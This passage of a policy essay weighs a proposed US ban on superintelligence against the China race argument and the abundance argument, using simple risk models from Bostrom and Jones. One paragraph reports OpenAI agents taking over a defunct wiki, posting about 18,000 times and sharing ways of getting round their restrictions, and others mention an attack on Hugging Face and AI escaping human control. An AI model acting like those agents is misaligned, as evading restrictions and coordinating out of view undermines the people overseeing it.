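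Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives a much smaller figure, a 2.7 percent difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. But a percentage difference in test scores is hard to convert into time. On Epoch's index, where GPT-5.2 scored about 152, eight points are only about 5 percent of the score but represent around half a year of progress. A gap of 2.7 percent could therefore still amount to several months, depending on the scale. China is months rather than decades behind, which is close in the sense that matters to the race argument.

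If American companies stopped with a lead of *G* months, and Chinese companies then advanced at a fraction *r* of the old American pace, they would catch up in *G*/*r* months. A seven-month lead would last seven months if Chinese companies moved at full pace and 14 at half pace. The Ban Act's pause, which depends on a new cabinet department and its rules, would probably last longer than either.

Hyams thinks *r* would be low. Chinese companies own an estimated 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and much of their progress has come from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency complained in September of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If Hyams is right, Chinese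 developers would slow down once the models they copy stopped improving.

Hyams is on the board of a super PAC that supports limits on AI, but the reasoning is sound up to a point. A student who copies a stronger student's homework can get about the same mark but will find it much harder to get a better one. Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily stop, though. They would have to make the advances themselves, more slowly and with fewer chips, but they could keep working on them for as long as the American ban lasted.

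In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines other reasons people give for expecting China to surge ahead, including talent, electricity and data. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use without advanced chips. China's large population doesn't give its companies much of an advantage in data either. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and the big Chinese platforms are closed to outside crawlers.

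Her evidence is strongest for a slowdown of a few months, the case she discusses. Talent and electricity would matter more if American laboratories closed for good. Many of the Chinese-born researchers, who make up more than a third of America's top researchers, would then have to find other work, and some would probably return to China.

Amodei agrees that the lead matters and builds his plan around it. He writes that if democratic countries slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Epoch's average would allow a total slowdown of about seven months, much less than the extra year or two of study he hopes for. He therefore needs either a larger lead or China's agreement to slow down too.

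When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit. That would be so even if everyone who used it were sincere, because a country afraid of losing its lead can always want a longer one.

### Selling chips to a rival

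Export controls on chips are the main American tool for extending the lead. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was building its own, and that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

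The 5 percent that Hyams cites covers the chips that Chinese companies own. They can also rent computing power abroad, which the Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, its new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies.

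Administration officials disagree about how strictly to limit chip sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, as Huang did, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell only "older chips". He also said that if America sold none, the Chinese would "make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He suggested to Fox News that China might get Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

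Hyams thinks these sales show that the administration does not believe its own warnings about China. That doesn't necessarily follow, because selling a rival your second-best chips may keep it dependent on you and take customers away from its own chipmakers. But anyone who believes that a lead of a few months will decide the future of the world should be very reluctant to sell the rival anything that shortens that lead. Such sales make more sense if AI is an ordinary industry in which America wants a large market share.

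Supporters of a ban have good reason to like export controls on chips, because the controls lengthen the American lead without making any American model more dangerous. With a longer lead, the United States could pause for longer before China caught up. But Beijing sees the controls as containment, and loosening them was one of Xi's main requests in September. Washington could offer to relax them in return for limits on AI, but if the agreement later collapsed, it could not take back the chips China had already bought.

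### The prize for coming first

In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei compared very powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, each a polymath at the level of a Nobel Prize winner. He expected it to speed up the economy and science, and probably to help a country analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones. A government that had such AI would be far stronger than rivals that did not.

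It is much less clear whether the leader would stay stronger. A rival seven months behind would have its own country of geniuses seven months later, unless the leader had pulled away or had used the time to stop it. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union had one by 1949, which suggests that a monopoly on a decisive weapon can end within a few years. Hyams uses this history to argue for international cooperation, but it supports that argument only weakly, because the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968, when the two superpowers already had thousands of warheads each.

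Advocates of racing can answer that a superintelligence, unlike an atomic bomb, might design a better version of itself. With such recursive self-improvement, a seven-month lead could grow until nobody could close it. Measurements up to September 2026 showed no such acceleration, though they are weak evidence of what will happen later.

This answer creates a problem for its advocates, because the faster a system improves itself, the less time its makers have to find out whether they still control it. The conditions that would make an American victory permanent are therefore also the ones in which the system is most likely to escape human control, in which case neither country would win. Advocates could resolve this by showing that researchers will know how to control such a system before it takes off. According to Hubinger, Anthropic did not yet have a plan for this in September.

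Many people who talk about the race mean something less dramatic than a race to build superintelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so when he told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", he may have meant only that the leader in AI will be rich and powerful. Qian observes that people confuse having the most capable models with commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models, and how widely businesses adopt AI. A country could lead in all of these without building a superintelligence. Such a race is a reason to oppose a general pause, but not to oppose a ban on superintelligence.

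### Weighing a Chinese lead against a lost one

Amodei warned of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead. The case for this is strong. A one-party state with a superintelligence could watch everyone, run its armed forces without relying on soldiers who might refuse orders, and pressure every other government. No independent courts or elections could make it stop.

Supporters of a ban needn't dispute any of this. They say a superintelligence that escaped control would be as dangerous to Americans as to Chinese people, whoever built it. They therefore think the choice should depend on how likely an escape would be if both countries raced, compared with if only China carried on.

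The incidents of 2026 have mostly involved American AI. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents turned a defunct German software wiki into a message board in the spring, months before the attack on Hugging Face. They posted about 18,000 times and shared ways of getting round their restrictions. Khalid notes that neither episode involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. That doesn't show that Chinese laboratories are more careful, since American companies have more capable agents and may also be more willing to disclose what went wrong. Still, these incidents give little support to the assumption that AI is safe in American hands.

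A small calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let winning the race be worth 1 to the United States. Let *L* be the loss if China leads and *D* the cost if humans lose control of a superintelligence. If both countries race, let *c* be the chance of losing control and *w* the chance that the United States wins if nobody does. Racing is then worth

−*cD* + (1 − *c*)(*w* − (1 − *w*)*L*).

If the United States stops alone, China leads unless someone loses control, and the chance of that falls to *c*′, because a single runner has less reason to hurry. Stopping alone is worth

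−*c*′*D* − (1 − *c*′)*L*.

Suppose that *c* is 0.1, *c*′ is 0.05, *w* is 0.8 and *L* is 1. If *D* is 100, meaning that losing control is 100 times as bad as winning is good, racing has an expected value of −9.46 and stopping alone −5.95, so the United States should stop. If *D* is 10, the values are −0.46 and −1.45, so it should race. Racing becomes the better choice when *D* falls below about 30.

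Fear of a Chinese lead is not enough on its own to justify opposing a ban. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be five times as bad as an American win would be good can set *L* at 5. This raises the turning point to a *D* of about 91, so with a *D* of 100 that person should still prefer to stop.

The result is more sensitive to how much an American stop reduces the risk, which is the difference between *c* and *c*′. If stopping lowers the risk only from 10 percent to 9, *D* has to exceed 145 for it to be worthwhile for the United States to stop alone. If stopping does not lower the risk at all, because a Chinese laboratory would be just as reckless by itself, no value of *D* is high enough. The overall level of risk also matters. If the chance of losing control is 0.1 percent and an American stop halves it, *D* would have to be about 3,200.

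People who think that losing control means extinction will say that *D* is far more than 3,200, since it includes the lives of everyone on Earth. They have good reason to stop even if the odds of losing control are low, provided that stopping reduces them. Accelerationists usually dispute the odds instead. Sacks and Amodei could agree about China and still disagree about whether to slow down, because Amodei's *c* is much higher than Sacks's. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody can measure *c* or *c*′.

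The calculation assumes that China would certainly take a damaging lead if the United States stopped, which favours racing. If China instead had only an even chance of building superintelligence on its own, with a 10 percent chance of losing control if it did, and the United States lost nothing if China failed, stopping alone would be worth −0.05*D* − 0.45. The turning point would then drop from about 30 to about 20. The case for stopping gets stronger the more slowly China would progress without American models to copy.

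### A prohibition in both countries

Supporters of a ban reply that they do not want the United States to stop alone. Both the Statement and the Ban Act aim at a worldwide prohibition. The table uses the same assumptions to test this reply, giving the value to the United States of each combination of choices. A country that races alone has a 5 percent chance of losing control and otherwise wins. If neither races, the value is zero.

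| | *D* = 10 | *D* = 25 | *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | −0.46 | −1.96 | −9.46 |
| Only China races | −1.45 | −2.20 | −5.95 |
| Only the United States races | 0.45 | −0.30 | −4.05 |
| Neither races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column a mutual ban is better than a mutual race. With the same odds, racing would beat a mutual ban only if *D* were below 5.4, so someone who thinks a catastrophe would be only a few times as bad as a victory would be good should reject even a perfect treaty. The race argument gives no one else a reason to oppose a worldwide ban.

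If *D* is 10, the United States would gain by breaking the treaty, and so would a China that reasoned in the same way, so the treaty would do little unless each side could check on the other. If *D* is 25, neither would gain by cheating, but each would still race if it expected the other to, so they would mostly need reassurance that the other would stop. If *D* is 100, the United States should stop regardless of what China does.

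Persuading Beijing that superintelligence is very dangerous to China could therefore do as much as inspecting its data centres. That effort could begin with Chen's worry about party rule, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would end party rule as surely as it would end American democracy.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments have at least started talking. Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety, and former American officials told the South China Morning Post that these would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, which China's commerce ministry counted as the first dialogue.

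At their September summit, the United States and China set up a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, though the American one refers to the risks and benefits of "SI" and the Chinese one to those of "AI". Neither mentions a limit on what anyone may build.

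At the Security Council, Amodei had asked countries to begin with something all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways of verifying each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing agreed on alerts but not on the ban or the verification.

Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Back at the White House, Trump said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details, but KJZZ noted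 that the proposal was new for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China.

The agreement on military AI is less substantial than Bessent's account suggests. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The Americans had not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

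The rule on chips in foreign data centres came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China urgently needs to stop the spiral of export controls. The tariff truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

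The administration holding these talks also claims that China will not discuss AI risks. The talks weaken that claim, but they do not show that China would accept a ban. Bessent sees no conflict between guardrails and the race. He said that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

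### If the United States goes first

The Ban Act's pause would take effect whether or not other countries joined it. The bill requires the government to seek international agreements, as MeriTalk reports, but that requirement would not end the American pause if China refused.

If the talks failed, the United States would be in the same position as if it had stopped alone. Chinese companies would catch up within about seven months if they advanced at the old American pace, or later if they depended on copying. Congress could then repeal the ban, but the American laboratories would have lost staff and would need time to restart. The race that followed might well be more dangerous than the present one, because two countries that are level have less room to delay a release for testing than one that is comfortably ahead.

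Going first would have some diplomatic value. Beijing calls American proposals for a slowdown a disguised attempt to contain China, and that charge would be harder to make against a country that had closed its own most advanced projects. But the United States would get nothing in return for restraint that China might have made concessions to secure. The bill's export controls would make things worse by continuing the pressure that Beijing complains about.

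Congress could reduce the danger by separating the bill's prohibition on superintelligence from its general pause. The prohibition alone would not restrict any company until one came close to building superintelligence, so the United States could pass it now and negotiate in the meantime. The pause would restrict companies immediately, so the race argument applies to it from the first day. Congress could also make the prohibition take effect only when China adopted the same rule, or allow the president to suspend it on good evidence that China was about to build a superintelligence, though a president who wanted to race could abuse that power.

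CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. Supporters of a limit will therefore have more influence over legislation from January 2027, though any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

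## The abundance argument: what a ban would cost in lives and growth

A treaty that stopped both the United States and China from building superintelligence would remove the fear of losing a race, but it might still do great harm. Many opponents of a ban believe that superintelligence would cure diseases and make almost everyone richer. If they are right, people would needlessly die or stay poor every year without it, however well the treaty worked.

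### "A form of murder"

Marc Andreessen made the abundance argument in two essays in 2023. In June, he listed what AI would improve, from education and science to space travel and the arts, and called developing it a "moral obligation" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Shin (2023) described Andreessen's vision as a utopia of shared wealth and high productivity. In October, he went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing the AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder" (Andreessen, 2023). In January 2026, his firm rebroadcast Horowitz and Andreessen's 2023 conversation about the manifesto.

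Andreessen thinks an economy can grow only by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology. He thinks intelligence drives all other progress, so he sees AI as a "universal problem solver". Once intelligence and energy are cheap enough, he expects physical goods to cost about as much as pencils. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value their technology creates. On that estimate, the public would lose far more from a ban than investors like Andreessen would.

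Others in the industry have since made the abundance argument without the accusation. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman predicted that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s and that faster science would greatly improve people's lives. He also put solving the alignment problem ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widespread, which is close to the order the Statement's signatories want. A month later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg proposed giving everyone a superintelligence to pursue their own goals, and criticised rivals who would use it to automate all valuable work. On his view, a ban would deny people power over their own lives as well as cures.

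The accusation of murder is weak. It holds people who slow AI down responsible for the deaths AI would have prevented, and by the same reasoning people who speed it up are responsible for the deaths it causes. A reviewer in Fortune (2023) made roughly this reply, asking about the lives that AI might end. The principle also condemns too many people. An investor who backs a video game instead of a vaccine prevents a cure from existing, and nobody calls that murder. It is hard to deny, though, that deaths caused by delay matter and that anyone who proposes a delay should count them.

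Andreessen's examples of deaths that AI could prevent are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. A system could drive safely, spot an outbreak or tell friend from foe without outperforming every human at every kind of mental work, so his examples support AI in general much better than they support superintelligence.

### Counting the dead

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7 percent of those alive. Suppose superintelligence could end all death on the day it arrived, but might instead kill everyone. About 60 million people would then die during a one-year wait. If researchers used the year to make the system safer, each percentage point they took off the risk of extinction would save about 80 million lives in expectation. So if the delay cut the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, it would save more people now alive than it lost.

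No technology could end all death at once. If superintelligence prevented a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would cost 6 million lives, and a cut of 0.07 points would repay it. In general a short delay pays when

Δ*p* > *f* × *d* × *t*,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the risk of extinction, *f* the share of deaths that superintelligence would prevent, *d* the yearly death rate of 0.7 percent, and *t* the length of the delay in years.

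| Length of delay | Reduction in risk needed if superintelligence ends all death | Reduction needed if it prevents a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7 points | 0.07 points |
| 5 years | 3.5 points | 0.35 points |
| 20 years | 14 points | 1.4 points |

These figures count lives. Counting years of life instead would strengthen the case for delay in the last column, because most of the people saved would be old. If they gained ten years each and the average person lost forty to extinction, the 0.07 points would fall to about 0.02.

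Whether waiting would save lives overall depends on how large the risk is to begin with. At 10 percent, slightly below Evan Hubinger's estimate, a year's delay that removed a fourteenth of the risk would be worth it even if superintelligence made everyone immortal. At 0.5 percent, no amount of safety work could justify a year's delay if superintelligence made everyone immortal, because removing the whole risk would save fewer people than would die during that year. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, however, the delay would have to remove about a seventh of that 0.5 percent risk to be worth it.

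Andreessen's position on delay could therefore make sense if he thinks the risk is tiny and the medical gains are vast and quick. But he also expects institutions to slow AI's effects, and the more slowly hospitals adopt new cures, the fewer lives an earlier superintelligence would save in its first years.

### Bostrom's risky surgery

The most careful version of the argument comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to the danger. In February 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic summarised Bostrom's new position, which is that superintelligence could be worth pursuing for its health benefits even at some risk to humanity. Clark added that pausing near the very end might make sense but would be risky (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*).

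Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would rejuvenate people, so that everyone had the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. People would then live about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

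(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent is so much larger than the 0.7 points because Bostrom is comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. Everyone alive today would eventually die under a permanent ban, so a person who cared only about the present population and believed superintelligence could bring rejuvenation would accept almost any gamble to avoid one. The comparison is relevant to the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose, but much less so to a prohibition that ends when scientists know how to build superintelligence safely, which should be judged by the harm the delay would cause.

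Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, not to Russian roulette, because doing nothing is also fatal. The comparison is fair about mortality but leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses to risk only their own life, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would risk everyone's life without their consent. According to Townhall, a September 2026 poll found that a majority of respondents wanted an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence.

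Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should usually want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable do, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He thinks a policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to move faster. This is a serious objection to campaigners in rich countries, though it assumes that the poor would actually receive the new treatments.

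Bostrom then lets the decision-maker wait. Each year of delay, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by some fraction, but people keep dying. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at about eight months for a starting risk of 20 percent and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50 percent. The best delay is longest when research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting doesn't help if research makes no difference, and a short wait is enough if research works very fast. Bostrom concludes that the best delays are mostly modest.

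That conclusion rests partly on a simplification. Bostrom turns an average remaining life of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. Over a lifetime the average comes out right, but over the next few years the rate is more than three times too high, because most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will not die soon. By his formula, the time to launch comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

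(*m* − *m*′) / (*m* + *r*),

where *m* is the death rate before superintelligence, *m*′ the rate afterwards, and *r* the speed at which the risk declines (about 0.105 for a tenth a year). With his 2.5 percent, the launch point is a risk of 18.6 percent, which a starting risk of 20 percent reaches in eight months. With a realistic rate, which would climb from about 0.7 to 0.9 percent as today's population aged, the launch point is a risk of 6 or 7 percent, and reaching it takes ten or eleven years.

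Even with the correction, launching at once is still best for people now alive if the risk is already below about 5 percent and falls by only a tenth a year. Bostrom's other refinements can lengthen or shorten the best delay. In the 20 percent case, discounting future years at 3 percent a year lengthens it from eight months to 2.6 years, but if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay is zero. The correction still makes a large difference, lengthening the delay from eight months to a decade, and it relies on ordinary death statistics, not a more pessimistic view of AI.

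Bostrom's most useful suggestion is that, in most of his scenarios, the best plan is to build superintelligence fast and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can probe it directly and perhaps use it to help with the work, so he assumes that the risk would fall very quickly for a few months, then more slowly. This reasoning counts against the Ban Act's immediate pause, which would use up the delay while there was less to learn. But his plan assumes that a company could build a superintelligence and keep it contained while studying it, which is a lot to assume after the Hugging Face break-in.

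The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the argument abhorrent and calls it accelerationism. The label fits only the first half of Bostrom's advice. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

He thinks pauses could easily go wrong. A pause that came too early might discredit the next one. Research might move to less careful developers, or computing hardware might keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A pause might also become a permanent ban, either formally or because successive officials kept finding reasons to delay the launch. He would therefore rather have a leading company use its own lead to pause for precautions, since that pause would end when a competitor caught up. He grants that a rule allowing superintelligence once it met safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but he doubts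 that lawmakers could specify the standards precisely enough. The same doubt applies to the Statement's condition of scientific consensus.

### What growth is worth

Bostrom says little about prosperity, but Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist, weighed it against extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) examines how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might end the world in any given year. An economics journal published a peer-reviewed version in 2024. SIEPR, Jones's institute at Stanford, quotes him saying that AI could matter more than electricity or the internet and be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

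In the simplest case, the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year, about five times the historical American rate, and carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up", so what matters is how the answer changes with the assumptions. To compare growth with death, he uses the amounts people pay or demand for small changes in their risk of dying. These imply that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. He calls this ratio *v*. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

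*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *δ* is the yearly risk and *g* the growth rate. At today's American incomes, a year of 10 percent growth is therefore worth a risk of extinction of at most 10/6, or about 1.7 percent. If the real risk is 2 percent, society should never switch the AI on.

If the risk is 1 percent, society should run the AI until *v* has risen from six to ten. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with *γ*. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When *γ* is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

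In Jones's model, a higher *γ* means that a rich person gains less from becoming richer. With *γ* at 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. With *γ* at 2, it stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer, and accepts a 4 percent chance. With *γ* at 3, it stops after less than two and a half years. These cases assume the same AI and differ only in *γ*.

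Jones's reasoning also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich ones. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half times their own consumption, and should accept up to a 4 percent risk for a year of such growth. This is the best moral basis for the abundance argument, better than Andreessen's point about pencils, because the people with the most to gain from growth are poor and have no seat in the US Senate.

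In a second model, the whole risk of extinction comes on the day society adopts the AI. Jones compares AI that brings 10 percent growth with AI that brings infinite consumption immediately, and asks in each case what happens if the AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk that would be worth taking.

| *γ* | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
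|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Recalculating the table from Jones's equations gives the same figures. When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because well-being has a ceiling. Longer life raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. Jones explains that longer life and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", so extra years of life do not lose value the way extra dollars do.

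Jones's result comes mostly from the lower death rate, not from economic growth. He discounts the future by 1 percent a year, on top of a 1 percent annual chance of dying, so a life is worth about 1/0.02, or 50, years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or 67 years. Someone offered 67 years instead of 50 should accept up to a 25 percent chance of getting nothing, and growth adds only a few percentage points to that.

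Most economists think *γ* is above 1, and Jones finds the results at 1 unappealing. If *γ* is above 1, the abundance argument depends almost entirely on medicine. A person who opposes a ban because AI will make the world rich has a weak case unless the risk of extinction is below about 5 percent.

Like Bostrom's 97 percent, these limits come from comparing adopting the AI with never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until researchers have reduced the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds that possibility to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code that calculates the best length of pause. Correcting it made a pause the best choice in some cases where the uncorrected result was not to pause.

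### People who do not exist yet

The comparison so far counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later, while a year's delay would barely affect future generations, since superintelligence would probably still arrive before they were born. If 100 billion more people would otherwise live over the coming centuries, and each counts as much as someone alive today, extinction would mean losing 108 billion lives instead of about 8 billion. The reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay would then fall from 0.7 percentage points to less than 0.06, even if superintelligence ended all death.

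Bostrom's 2026 paper is about what is good for people now alive. He deliberately leaves future generations for later work, noting that he argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile from their point of view if the delays make extinction less likely. Citing the 2026 paper as a general case against delay therefore leaves out most of the people whom delay might protect.

Jones finds that giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if the AI only makes people richer. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, it falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

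This result compares adoption with never adopting, so it again counts against a permanent ban but not a delay. It also depends on counting extra people as extra value. In Jones's illustration, the number of births is fixed, so doubling lifespans doubles the population, and a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being should accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for that. But a society that wanted twice as many people could have twice as many children without risking extinction. Someone who values long lives for their own sake, and not the number of people alive, has no reason to accept the 90 percent.

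People who give great weight to future generations should therefore favour long delays and oppose permanent bans. According to Bostrom, even the best-known advocates of a global ban, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait.

### Cures without superintelligence

Supporters of a ban reply that cures can come from tool AI. If tool AI can deliver a share *q* of the medical benefit, only the remaining share depends on superintelligence, and the reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay falls from 0.7 × *f* points to 0.7 × *f* × (1 − *q*). If tool AI cured half of what superintelligence would cure, the required reduction would halve.

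The best evidence for a high *q* is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2023, Jones also listed drug discovery and the reading of medical images among the existing uses of AI.

But none of these has yet ended a major disease. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists early in designing a drug, but years of laboratory work and patient trials follow. AlphaFold also had unusual advantages, since its makers could train and test it on protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Nobody has a comparable collection of examples of reversed ageing.

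The most striking recent results came from general-purpose models that are not superintelligent by the Statement's definition. Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, writes in Townhall that unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have resolved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Supporters of a ban would have to stretch the word "tool" to cover these models. The results show that AI can produce a great deal of scientific value before it becomes superintelligent, and they suggest that this value increases as models become more general, as opponents of a pause would expect. How much of this work the Ban Act would stop depends on its definitions, but a pause on all advanced development would probably delay some useful systems along with the dangerous ones.

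Thayer wants AI companies to change how they use their computing power, a position that fits neither camp. He complains that AI leaders have spent years promising the end of disease, and that Amodei told readers in 2024 they were underestimating the benefits, yet Americans may fairly ask which diseases AI has cured. He cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40 percent of their computing power to run models for users, and says the rest goes towards recursive self-improvement. He wants each company to promise at least 75 percent to businesses, researchers and the public. Outside evaluators, whom the companies have already agreed to admit, would check compliance. He also wants President Trump to direct the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, towards curing cancer before his term ends. Developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing power to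 the programme.

Zuckerberg had argued, by Thayer's account, that devoting most computing power to serving people is one of the surest paths to safety, and Meta has pledged to do so. The idea appeals because it would redirect the industry without stopping it. But it would limit self-improvement only weakly, because a share of a growing total also grows. A company that now uses 60 percent of its computing power for research and training could use 25 percent and still do as much of both once its total had grown 2.4-fold. A promise to serve users also doesn't commit a company to medical work. Most of the other 75 percent might go to drafting emails and making videos, which would please customers and shareholders but not cure disease.

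The cancer deadline is not credible. A programme that began in late 2026 would have little more than two years to meet it. Richard Nixon's war on cancer and Joe Biden's Cancer Moonshot, which Thayer cites, both started with more time. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, and Thayer thinks a lack of computing power may now be what holds back biomedical discovery. A big enough data centre might remove that obstacle, but it would not shorten trials on patients.

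Bostrom also points to slow trials when he argues that AI weaker than superintelligence is unlikely to cut death rates quickly, though slow trials would delay a superintelligence's cures as well. He agrees, however, that if weaker AI did cut death rates quickly, the best date for superintelligence could be considerably later. He estimates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, spending 50 more years on safety research would lead to fewer deaths than spending ten would now. In one of his scenarios, the risk is 50 percent today and AI of the necessary power is five years away. The best pause after that point is 1.3 years, but it lengthens to 6.3 if deaths have already fallen to the level he expects superintelligence to achieve.

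The reply's weak point is that nobody knows *q*. It might be close to 1, if better data, better predictions and patient experiments are enough to cure the remaining diseases. It might be low, if curing Alzheimer's disease or ageing requires a system that can form its own hypotheses, plan years of research and understand the whole of biology at once. Such a system might also be able to do AI research, and so build its own successor. Supporters of tool AI have not shown that anyone can build a system that is excellent at biology but poor at AI research.

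That ignorance matters much less for a delay than for a permanent ban. Even if tools could deliver none of the benefit, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.7 percentage points. A permanent ban would deny everyone who will ever live whatever part of the benefit requires superintelligence, and its supporters cannot say how large that part is.

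## Whether superintelligence can be defined in law

How much useful AI a ban would rule out depends on how Congress defines superintelligence, and many opponents doubt that Congress can write a sensible definition. They argue that the law would have to be either too vague for people to know whether they are breaking it or, even if clear, so broad that it forbids systems people already rely on.

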